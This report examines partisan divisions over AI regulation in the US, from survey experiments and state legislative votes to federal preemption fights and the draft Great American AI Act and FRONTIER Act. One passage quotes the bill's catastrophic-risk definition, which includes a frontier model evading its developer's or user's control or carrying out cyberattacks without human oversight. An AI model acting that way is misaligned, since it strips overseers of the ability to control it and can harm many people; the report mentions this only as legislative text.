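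Surveys can't replace experiments on party labels. Neither the Annenberg question about Harris and Trump nor the Demand Progress poll on preemption had a comparison group that answered without the names. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch describe the differences between party supporters in their German and American survey as consistent with party cues, but those supporters may have chosen their party because they already held views similar to the party's.

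Toscano and Stone showed respondents statements about AI from well-known people without naming the speakers. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV's call for developers to cultivate moral discernment, 44% with Republican senator Josh Hawley's warning that AI works against working people, and 35% with a call from David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, to cut red tape. To test whether knowing the speaker changes agreement, the institute would only have had to show the names to a random half of the respondents.

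*How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) describes a more suitable design, a preregistered experiment that randomly varies both the content of a message about AI and who delivers it, then measures support for regulation. The project's abstract reports no results. A newer experiment, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, was due to finish in November 2026. In it, some participants reflect on their economic identity before they divide $100 among four organisations, so it tests the effect of identity rather than endorsement.

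In an experiment, Ma and Miles (2025) varied the parties' positions on an invented trade agreement. People supported it significantly less when their own party opposed it or the other party supported it. If AI rules work the same way, a president's endorsement of a safety law could reduce support for it among the other party's voters as well as raise it among the president's own. The effect may be smaller outside an experiment, though, because real news articles include other information alongside a party's position.

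Party cues also weaken when voters suspect the party's motives. Three experiments in Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* show that people follow their party much less if they learn that it took its position because of lobbyists and campaign donors. Voters who believed that AI companies had paid for a party's position would probably discount the party's endorsement in the same way.

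*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by Sophie Borwein and colleagues. People who expected AI to replace workers preferred policies that delay or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred help with retraining. These beliefs partly followed party lines. The researchers conclude that politicians could use these differences to divide voters over AI, but a survey taken at one time cannot show how many voters would follow.

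### A theory of why leaders might want a divided public

Kunievsky (2025) asks in *Polarization by Design* whether leaders who can divide voters would want to, now that AI makes persuasion cheaper. The paper is theoretical, based on a mathematical model and simulations, and offers no evidence that any leader has behaved this way. It applies to any policy that needs majority support, not just to rules for AI.

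In the model, a leader chooses between two policies in each period. The leader's preference depends on circumstances that change at random. A share *p* of the public supports the first policy, and the leader can enact it only if *p* is at least one half. The leader can change *p*, but the cost rises faster than the size of the change, so moving opinion by 10 points costs more than twice as much as moving it by 5. Polarisation is defined as ½ − |*p* − ½|, which is greatest when the public is evenly split.

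Suppose that getting the preferred policy is worth 100 units of effort to a leader, and that moving opinion by *x* percentage points takes *x*² units. Today 58% of the public supports the policy the leader wants, but there is an even chance that the leader will want the other policy tomorrow. Opinion would then have to move by 8 points, which takes 64 units, so the expected effort is 32 if the leader does nothing today. If the leader instead uses 9 units today to reduce support to 55%, a change tomorrow would take 25 units, or 12.5 on average, for an expected total of 21.5. The leader gains by shrinking the existing majority because a more evenly divided public takes less effort to move if the leader's preference changes.

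Kunievsky proves that a single leader in this model never gains by moving opinion further from an even split. The leader intervenes in more cases when persuasion costs less. In the example, a leader who started with 65% support would leave it unchanged at the original cost, but would reduce it to 60% at a quarter of that cost.

This incentive can reverse if the next leader is a rival who always wants the opposite policy. If winning is worth 100 to the rival, they would spend 64 to overturn a 58% majority, but overturning a 60% majority would cost 100 and leave no gain. The first leader can therefore discourage the rival by spending 4 today to raise support from 58% to 60%. Kunievsky calls such positions "semi-locks". The protection is only partial because circumstances may change so that the rival wants the protected policy.

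With two leaders, cheaper persuasion can increase or reduce polarisation. If persuasion became four times cheaper in the example, the first leader would need 70% support to discourage the rival, and might pay to build that larger majority. But if it became cheap enough, no majority would be large enough to discourage the rival. In Kunievsky's long-run simulations, both leaders then push the public towards an even split.

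Polarisation in the model is different from the partisan gap. It would be at its highest if half of Democrats and half of Republicans supported a rule, even though the parties would not differ. In the model, a simple majority of the public decides the outcome, whereas most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

In Kunievsky's model, voters also ignore who is trying to persuade them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held about economic policy. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against their party made the conversation 28% less persuasive. A rival who is out of power could therefore make a leader's persuasion less effective by attacking the chatbot's credibility, whereas in the model only the leader in office can influence opinion.

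## Studies of legislators: what makes them divide by party

In Kunievsky's model, leaders already know which policy they prefer, but American legislators who voted on AI before 2023 usually had no party position to follow. Their votes let researchers study what divides a legislature on a new subject. Most of the evidence comes from the states, whose early AI laws covered uses such as hiring and insurance. None of the closely studied laws applied to frontier AI developers. The studies are therefore more useful for explaining how party conflict starts than for predicting votes on a particular federal bill.

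### Four partisan triggers

Jacobson and colleagues examine four partisan triggers: how sponsors define the problem, which policy tool they choose, which outside groups take part, and which policy area the bill belongs to. For example, the sponsor of a bill on software that screens job applicants may stress that nobody can see how the software works, which is a fairly new problem, or that it puts racial minorities at a disadvantage, which revives an existing argument between the parties.

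Sponsors also have some choice over which policy area a bill falls under. A limit on facial recognition can be a bill about crime, schools or government technology, and each area has its own interest groups and party history. Jacobson and colleagues call the search for the most favorable area "subsystem shopping". AI suits this tactic because it touches many policy areas.

Legislators who all want to beat China in AI may still vote in opposite ways on the policies meant to achieve that. Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers*, an industry group's study of congressional hearings in 2023, found that Republicans were far more likely than Democrats to raise China and American competitiveness. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) later reported that the idea of a race with China had come to appeal to both parties.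 But Joe Khawam of the Law Reform Institute, which helps opposing groups draft legislation together, told Roll Call that people use the race to justify policies as different as preemption, faster infrastructure construction and export controls.

### What state legislators told researchers

In December 2021 Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators. Only 129 offices in 44 states took part, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators. Legislators who answer an unexpected email about AI policy are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues. The sample also included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the survey would probably miss a true gap of 15 points between the parties.

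The parties gave similar answers to general questions. Overall, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 96% agreed that AI needed careful management. The gaps were much larger when a question mentioned formal regulation, the police or the military.

| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 6 |
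| Would support data privacy legislation | 70% | 61% | 9 |
| Government should regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% | 29 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: self-driving cars | 28% | 31% | 3 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: automated recommendations | 53% | 48% | 5 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: automation of work | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: police use | 51% | 18% | 33 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 36 |

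Gaps of about 30 points are unlikely to be due to chance, even in a sample of this size. But the wording may explain part of the gap on policing. The question included civil rights groups' belief that predictive software simply increased arrests in minority neighbourhoods. That contains two of the triggers: a problem defined by race and a stakeholder that many Republicans see as an opponent. A question about wrongful arrests might have produced a smaller gap.

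Support for requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products did not differ significantly by party. Only 45% of legislators supported the requirement, though it was the second most popular proposal after privacy legislation. Most legislators wanted to start regulating AI, but privacy was the only subject on which a majority supported a law.

Republicans were also about 31 points less likely than Democrats to support building up the government's expertise in AI. This would put no burden on companies, so the cost to business cannot be the only reason for their reluctance. They also seem to object to a larger government in itself. The parties did not differ significantly on funding AI research, which also costs public money.

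The survey asked legislators to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI. The parties differed most over private companies, which Republicans ranked a standard deviation higher than Democrats did. Democrats ranked the federal government, international bodies and, in general, academics higher than Republicans did. But on questions about ethical and social effects, both parties on average ranked academics second. Academics may therefore be useful witnesses, at least on that subject, for a sponsor who needs votes from both parties.

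Jacobson and colleagues also looked for patterns in the answers to 12 questions from the 91 legislators who had answered all of them. The main pattern, which accounted for 54% of the variation, ran from enthusiasm for innovation to support for ethics and careful management. In early 2022, party had little to do with a legislator's place on it. A second pattern, which was related to party, accounted for another 21%.

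### Idaho, Illinois and Colorado

States enacted 19 laws specifically on AI between 2019 and 2022, and most funded education, promoted the industry or set up a study. Jacobson and colleagues used votes, hearings and floor speeches to examine four cases in which a state did regulate.

In 2019 Idaho's Republican-dominated legislature considered a bill on software that helps courts decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The original version required the software to be free of bias, and supporters argued in committee that it could let in racial bias. One representative denied that such bias existed. A witness for the state's criminal defence lawyers said the existing bail system was unfair and called the bill a "solution in search of a problem". The sponsor, Representative Chaney, a Republican, then changed his argument, saying his main concern was that nobody could know how much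 weight the software gave to each factor. The bill narrowly got out of committee. Legislators removed the bias requirement but kept a right for the public to inspect the documents behind each tool, even if they contained trade secrets. Both chambers passed this version unanimously.

The change of argument helped, but the bill had other advantages. Its most active outside supporter was the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, which lose business when courts release defendants without bail. Industries that AI threatens can have good reason to want it regulated, and Republicans who usually listen to business may then support a rule they would otherwise resist. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) also told legislators about a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Hearing about the case won over some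 of the bill's opponents, perhaps because they saw that the state itself had got into trouble with software it did not understand.

In 2019 Illinois passed a law requiring employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. No outside group seriously resisted it, and representatives of the Chamber of Commerce registered their support. Representative Davidsmeyer, a Republican, called it a good "personal protection bill". Two years later the legislature amended the law so that employers that relied only on AI to choose whom to interview in person would have to report to the state the race and ethnicity of applicants, interviewees and people hired. The amendment contained no penalties, and Representative Wheeler, also a Republican, argued that the burden would be minimal. Some legislators still thought the burden too great for small businesses, and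 a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against the amendment.

Between the two Illinois votes, the policy tool changed from notice to reporting, and the problem it addressed changed from privacy to racial bias. The case therefore can't show which change lost Republican votes.

Colorado provides a sharper contrast. In 2021 it passed a law to prevent insurers from discriminating through the data and algorithms they use. It required insurers to test their own systems and report the results. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents either opposed the bill or asked for major changes, while 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. The vote followed party lines, and the bill became law because Democrats controlled the legislature.

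The next year Colorado stopped its police forces and public schools from acquiring more facial recognition systems while a working group developed a policy, and set interim rules for the systems they already had. This was stricter than self-testing, yet it won more Republican votes, including some from vocal opponents of the insurance bill. All six academics who gave evidence supported it. Only two witnesses opposed it, one from the Security Industry Association and one from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company founded in 2017 that had little experience of lobbying. The association of police chiefs, whose members would be subject to the restrictions, supported a pause.

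Jacobson and colleagues suggest that the academics, the divided users and the combination of policing with education helped to keep Republicans from uniting against the bill. Whom the laws restricted may have mattered at least as much, since the insurance law told private companies how to run their business, while the facial recognition law limited what public bodies could do to citizens. A Republican who distrusts government has a reason to oppose the insurance law and support the facial recognition law. Idaho's law also dealt with public use of AI, and Jacobson and colleagues note that civil liberties are especially prominent there. But the four cases differ in too many ways to show which difference was decisive.

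Lobbying on AI has become better organised since 2022, which could make it harder to repeat what happened in Colorado that year. One method is the model bill, a text that an interest group writes for legislators to introduce. ACLU's *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (2026) describes a comparison of bill texts that found the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 very similar to a model from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The comparison also covered a model bill from Workday, a business software company. When each side brings its own text, legislators can tell early whose bill they are voting for.

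### Was the early agreement real?

Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the early cooperation was a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may have accepted notice and consent requirements because they cost businesses little and implied that the state approved of the technology. Democrats may have accepted them because nothing stronger could pass, or as a first step towards stricter rules. Representative Flowers, an Illinois Democrat, complained at the time that notice alone might do nothing about racial discrimination while giving employers cover to use AI.

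If this theory is right, Republican support should fall as rules get stricter. The Illinois votes fit it only loosely, since most Republicans voted for the reporting duty too. Colorado's facial recognition law doesn't fit, because a stricter rule there won more Republican votes. The theory fits the evidence better if we limit it to rules for private companies.

The partisan gap over regulating AI narrowed among local officials as AI became a familiar subject. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected county, town and township officials, one of 524 officials in spring 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and one of 504 in spring 2023, after it did. The share of Republicans who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68%, and the share of Democrats from 75% to 84%, which halved the gap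 from 32 points to 16.

So the parties moved closer together, at least on the general principle of regulating AI. The two surveys drew separate samples, so some of the change could come from who answered, and other events that year may have contributed alongside ChatGPT. Hatz and colleagues also found that Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of AI's effects, but Democrats were still more supportive of bias audits for hiring software, stronger antitrust rules and regulation to make AI systems safe, robust and fair. Republicans may have come to accept that AI needs rules, but not the particular rules Democrats want.

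The 2022 figures also cast some doubt on the agreement that Jacobson and colleagues found a few months earlier. State legislators of both parties wanted to "start regulating AI now", but local officials differed by 32 points by party on whether AI "should be regulated by the government". The two groups held different offices, but the gap is close to the 29 points by which state legislators differed on formal regulation. Naming the government as the regulator may be enough to reveal a party difference that a question about timing does not.

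Legislators' votes are better evidence than their opinions, because they have to defend their votes. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) examines final votes on state AI bills from 2019 to 2022. Two people read each bill and classed it as consumer protection if it guarded the public against misuse of AI or promoted equal opportunity. The rest mostly concerned economic development. On consumer protection bills, the estimated chance of a yes vote was 99.8% for a Democrat and 84% for a similar Republican. The researchers found no clear party difference on the other bills.

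A gap of 16 points is modest and means about five in six Republicans voted for the more divisive kind of bill. The category is also broad, covering Illinois's reporting duty and Colorado's insurance law but also an Illinois bill that set up a task force on the future of work. These results support the idea that a bill's purpose can divide legislators, but they can't separate the effect of the purpose from that of the tool.

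Parinandi and colleagues also found that votes on AI became more partisan over time. They were at first less partisan than votes on other subjects, but by 2022 they were more partisan than average. A change in the kind of bill may explain some of this trend. Seven of the 14 bills the researchers list for 2019 were about consumer protection, compared with six of the seven for 2022. A legislature that votes on more divisive bills will look more divided even if no member has changed their mind. The researchers controlled for lasting differences between states but not for the type of bill, and they don't claim to have found the cause of the trend.

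This shift makes it hard to say that an earlier agreement broke down. It seems at least as likely that legislators began with the proposals they agreed on and took up the others later.

### What members of Congress propose and say

Few AI bills reach a vote, so studies of Congress have to rely more on words than on votes. In the Niskanen Center podcast *Making AI policy* (2025), the political scientist Heonuk Ha describes an analysis of 204 AI bills introduced between 2021 and 2024. Democrats sponsored about 70% of them. Ha used software to group texts by shared words, and a dictionary of positive and negative words to measure the tone of each bill's summary. Democratic bills dealt more with education and public welfare, and Republican bills more with national security, defence and reducing risk. Democratic bills were also more positive about AI.

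The finding on tone is weaker than the finding on subjects. The summaries usually had only 50 to 100 words, and Ha acknowledges that counting positive and negative words can miss context. A summary that mentions "safe" and "fair" AI may score as positive even if the bill would restrict companies. Sponsorship also shows only what a member wants to propose, not which of the other party's bills that member would vote for.

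Two lawmakers who introduced AI bills on the same day in September 2025 disagreed over policy tools. Broadband Breakfast's *Democratic and Republican Lawmakers Introduce Two Opposing AI Bills* (2025) reports that Yvette Clarke, a Democrat, wanted strong safeguards on automated decisions in sensitive areas, while Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, wanted a national framework that would limit regulation.

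By 2026 the parties in Congress had moved further apart in public. Soon after Trump's order of June 2026, the journalist Anusha Mathur published a database of members' statements and bills in NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*. She classed 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and a few independents as generally positive about AI, generally critical or mixed. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical. In each party, fewer than 15% held the other party's majority view.

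Mathur calls the method inherently subjective, and some of the choices probably made the parties look further apart than they are. A member who sponsored a bill to protect state AI laws was likely to count as critical of AI, although a person can like AI and still want states to regulate it. The database also covers fewer than half of all members, and those who speak about AI may hold stronger views than those who don't.

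Mathur emailed all the members to check their classification, and staff for several Democrats objected to the word "critical". About a dozen Democrats moved to "mixed" after these exchanges. Without those changes, almost 70% of Democrats would have counted as critical. The only Republican office to ask for a change wanted its member classed as positive instead of mixed. So Republicans were comfortable with their party's position, while some Democrats didn't want to be known as opponents of AI. Those Democrats might be open to a compromise that protects the industry from the strictest rules. They may also have been thinking of donors, since AI companies were spending heavily on the 2026 elections.

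Democrats' bills were more positive than Republicans' in Ha's data, but their statements were more critical in Mathur's. The two studies' methods differ too much to measure a reversal, but voters changed sides in the same years, and control of the White House changed in January 2025. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, told NOTUS that Trump's hands-off approach had "really set things back in Congress".

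Neither study separates frontier AI from AI in general. A forum post, *What Washington says about AGI*, comes closer by looking at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as a person. The post used one language model to collect public statements by each member of Congress and another to score them. Only about 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously, and the scores showed no obvious split by party. The members most worried about human extinction were mostly Democrats, while the most conservative members were more likely to talk about AI only in terms of competition with China. The first model found no substantial statements from 151 members, and the post warns that the scores are noisy. If the pattern is right, Democrats and Republicans who expect very powerful AI draw different conclusions from it, much as state legislators did with more ordinary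 software.

Of 147 pieces of AI legislation enacted by Congress between January 2020 and March 2025, most came from annual defence authorisation acts, according to *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam, 2025). This could be subsystem shopping, in which legislators move an issue to a policy area with less conflict. But defence is not obviously such an area for AI, since state legislators disagreed more about autonomous weapons than about any other use in the survey. Legislators more likely use defence bills because Congress passes one every year.

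### The bills that failed

Jacobson and colleagues studied four cases, all of which became law. They chose enacted laws partly because these leave a fuller record of hearings and votes, and they acknowledge that this choice excludes bills that party conflict may have killed. The roll-call study has the same problem. Parinandi and colleagues counted 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law, but their voting figures cover only bills that reached a vote. Leaders and committee chairs tend to hold back bills that would lose. The 84% support among Republicans therefore does not show how Republican senators would treat a consumer protection bill in Washington.

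Colorado's insurance law passed over Republican opposition because it needed only a simple majority. In the US Senate, 41 members united against it would have stopped it. A study of state laws can show what divides the parties, but it will understate how often division prevents a law from passing.

Cosponsorship could provide some of the missing evidence, because members can cosponsor a bill that never gets a hearing. *Congressional Bipartisanship Scores by Member and Issue Area, 1983–2024* (Dobson and Lollis, 2026) uses cosponsorship to measure how often members of Congress support the other party's bills from the day they are introduced. The data cover 147,669 bills in 34 policy areas. A researcher could pick out the AI bills and see which problems and tools attracted sponsors from both parties, including in bills that failed.

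An experiment would separate the triggers even better. The survey of state legislators followed up a field experiment in which Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff studied how stories and expert information affect legislators' engagement with AI policy. But a legislator who becomes interested in AI may go on to support or oppose a rule. To test the triggers, researchers could send legislators the same proposal with a randomly chosen justification, such as secrecy or racial bias, and ask whether they would vote for it.

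Most state lawmaking on AI is also more recent than these studies. Virginia Commonwealth University counted nearly 900 state AI bills between 2019 and 2024, of which 142 passed. Most came after 2022, the last year in the data of Jacobson and colleagues and of Parinandi and colleagues, and states began to pass laws on frontier AI only later. Parinandi told the Niskanen Center in 2025 that the roll-call study was already dated. Parinandi thought politicians of both parties had come to see AI as a source of investment, and many Democrats had become hesitant to restrict the industry. A governor competing for a data centre may therefore resist a strict AI law whichever party wrote it.

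## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131 of them, according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, cited in Broadband Breakfast. Republicans in Washington tried to override such laws three times that year, through a budget bill, a defence bill and a presidential order. In 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House tried again, offering federal safety rules in return. By early December 2026 none of these efforts had produced a federal statute.

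### The 99–1 vote

The budget bill contained a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Because this was a budget bill, Republicans could pass it without Democratic votes. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats at the time, so the 47 Democrats and independents needed at least four Republican votes to remove the moratorium. The *2026 AI Policy And Semiconductor Outlook* (2026), from the law firm Mintz, cites the vote as evidence of how contested preemption is even among Republicans.

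Some of the 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium may still have supported some form of preemption. Once 51 senators were sure to remove it, the others gained nothing by voting to keep it, and they would have had to defend that vote at home. This version of preemption would also have lasted ten years and put no federal safety rules in place of the state ones. A senator who wanted a shorter freeze, or a federal standard first, had good reason to vote against it.

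Two of the 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium later worked for preemption. Ted Cruz had been the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate but voted to remove it when it was about to lose. By February 2026 he was working on new legislation to limit state rules, according to Mintz. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who proposed removing the moratorium, put a preemption clause in her own AI bill the year after the vote.

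### A presidential order and a Senate draft

In November 2025 Republicans were again circulating language to override state AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence authorisation act. Senators can filibuster that act, unlike the budget bill, so it needed Democratic votes. Congress passed the act without the preemption language. Democrats could have blocked the language on their own, but no recorded vote shows how many Republicans would have joined them.

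On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order that called for a single, "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI. The order tried to discourage states from regulating AI through lawsuits and the loss of federal money. It did not cancel any state law, and Wilson Elser's *Executive Order On AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations Over State AI Laws* (2026) explains that states can keep enforcing their laws until a court blocks them. California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

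The attorney general set up a task force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court, for example by arguing that they burden trade between states. It had filed no suits by March, partly because the order first required the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered "onerous", according to Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026).

The funding at risk came from a $42.5 billion federal programme to extend broadband internet. States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to the money left over after paying for new connections, about $21 billion nationally according to Mondaq. Under the order, agencies also had to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. Democrats and some Trump supporters opposed the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

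The threats didn't stop states from legislating. New York's governor signed a frontier AI law eight days after the order, and Connecticut adopted a broad AI law in 2026. But in May 2026 Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law based on notice while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports. The lawsuits may have hastened that change, but no court had ruled on them.

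In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal law overrides state AI laws like Colorado's where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. Congress has that power, and on 20 March the White House had published a framework asking it to set a national standard.

Blackburn's draft, also from March, has 17 titles, with the preemption clause in the last. Others cover labels that show where digital content came from, copyright in training data, and federal agencies' use of AI, according to her Senate office's contents list. This breadth gives supporters of new protections a reason to accept preemption. But copyright alone could turn either AI companies or the creative industries against the bill, and each added subject gives another committee a claim to review it. The draft has not become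 law.

### The June draft: federal rules in exchange for preemption

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill called the Great American AI Act. Two more members of each party joined them, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The draft also included parts of several existing bipartisan bills on subjects from cybersecurity to AI education, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

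For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. States would have kept their general laws and their power to regulate how people use AI, and injured people could still have sued under common law. For example, a state could still have forbidden employers to use a discriminatory hiring program, but it could not have told developers how to train or test the model behind it.

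Trahan's office said the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft did not distinguish federalizing state laws from preempting them. The draft would also have overridden a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

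In return, federal law would have placed binding duties on large frontier developers. These were companies that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including the revenue of affiliated companies. Each would have had to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage to property, in one of three ways:

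- It gives help that is not publicly available in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition leaves out most of the harms that state AI laws address, such as discrimination, fraud and harm to children's mental health. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the surveillance and military uses that worry many civil liberties groups would not count.

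Developers would have had to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists fines of up to $1 million a day. Reports would have gone to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. CAISI would have received $100 million a year for three years and would have licensed the auditors that large developers had to hire. Those auditors would have checked compliance every six months, with full access to company records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast.

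The auditors would also have judged whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed the remaining risk. This definition does not settle how to weigh a possible medical discovery against a small chance of mass death, so the dispute between innovation and safety would have continued within each audit. Keith reports that in December Schruers made a similar point about AI audits in general, arguing that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure.

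Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote that technology companies would use the preemption clause to challenge other state laws in court. Their concern is plausible because development and use are hard to separate. For example, a state law requiring chatbots to refuse sexual conversations with children sounds like a rule about use, but a developer might have to retrain its model to comply.

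### Eleven bills and the FRONTIER Act

As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Obernolte and Trahan therefore divided most of it into 11 bills and put the safety rules in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the 11 bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a recombined package in December.

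Splitting the draft allowed work on research, teaching and the workforce to proceed without agreement on preemption. Like the AI laws of 2017 to 2022, these parts mostly fund programmes or direct the government itself. Splitting the draft also left the FRONTIER Act without the popular provisions that might have won it votes, which may be why Obernolte wanted to recombine the package before a floor vote.

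The FRONTIER Act was more than an extract from the June draft, as the table shows.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers have the main duties | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, over three years |
| Outside checks | Licensed auditors every six months | Independent audit every year, plus continuing assessment of the very largest developers |
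| Emergency power to stop a model | None | Yes, for the Commerce Secretary |
| State laws overridden | Laws that target model development | Duties on developers to disclose, audit or report catastrophic risks and safety incidents |
| When preemption ends | After three years | No end date |

The new threshold depends mainly on spending. The main duties in the July bill would apply to a company that earned $60 million last year but has spent $2 billion on AI development over three years, while those in the June draft would not have. The reverse is true of a company with $600 million in revenue and $500 million in AI spending. The change suits an industry in which a developer can build a very powerful model before it has many customers.

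The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would allow the Commerce Secretary to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. Companies that disobeyed an order could pay up to $10 million per violation per day, and people who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

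This raises a question of due process as well as safety. A developer could request a hearing from the Commerce Department within ten days, but could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final order was issued, unless it argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. The government could therefore keep a lawful product off the market for several weeks before a judge considered the evidence. But no federal official, including the president, could restrict a model for this reason in any other way. That limit might appeal to people who fear a president would use safety as a pretext to punish a company.

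The preemption clause became narrower but lost its end date. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes the clause as targeting state frontier safety laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. States could still protect minors, regulate the people and companies that use AI, and set rules for their own agencies. The exception for minors addresses part of the state lawmakers' objection.

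Some outside groups that had disliked the June draft welcomed these changes. Nat Purser of the auditing organisation AVERI praised the narrower preemption and strong audits in comments published by Capitol Releases. Trahan's office quoted nine organisations supporting the bill, but CCIA was not one of them.

The sponsors emphasised different benefits of the bill, but they only had to agree that it was better than no law. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), the Republican Scott Franklin stressed that small firms would avoid unnecessary federal rules. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, called the risks a "four-alarm fire" and the bill an imperfect first step that could pass.

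### Trahan's November rewrite

On 19 November, after Democrats had won the House and Senate, Trahan published a summary of a new version, but she had not released the full text by late November. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that it would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not endorsed the changes by 1 December, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

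A federal floor may be hard to apply. Suppose federal law gives developers 15 days to report any serious incident, while a state gives them three days but covers only incidents that injure someone. The state law is stricter on time but weaker on coverage, so someone would have to decide whether it is more protective overall. If courts decided case by case, companies could wait years to learn which rules applied.

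The rewrite also means developers would accept the federal duties but no longer get a single national rule on catastrophic risk in return. Republicans who backed the deal mainly for uniformity therefore have less reason to support it now, and Democrats would still need some Republican votes in the Senate.

State elections made a deal on federal limits to state AI laws even harder to reach. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats now hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more state governments. They can expect to pass more state AI laws, which gives industry more reason to seek such limits and Democrats more reason to reject them.

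### Is there a patchwork?

The main argument for preemption is that companies face a patchwork of conflicting rules. Two laws conflict only if obeying one means breaking the other. The 131 state laws of 2025 do not prove that this happens, because laws on deepfakes, hiring and data privacy can differ without conflicting. Schruers gives a closer example, laws that require websites to check users' ages but restrict the personal data they could use to do so. However, those laws concern online safety rather than frontier AI.

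Proposals on frontier AI have been fairly similar. Utah's failed bill used the same computing threshold, revenue threshold and 15-day reporting period as the later June draft in Congress. A company that met the strictest version of each duty could probably obey most such laws at once. Companies are more likely to be confused by laws on how people use AI, because states have passed many kinds. Both of Obernolte and Trahan's texts would leave most of those laws in place, so they would remove only a small part of the patchwork that companies complain about.

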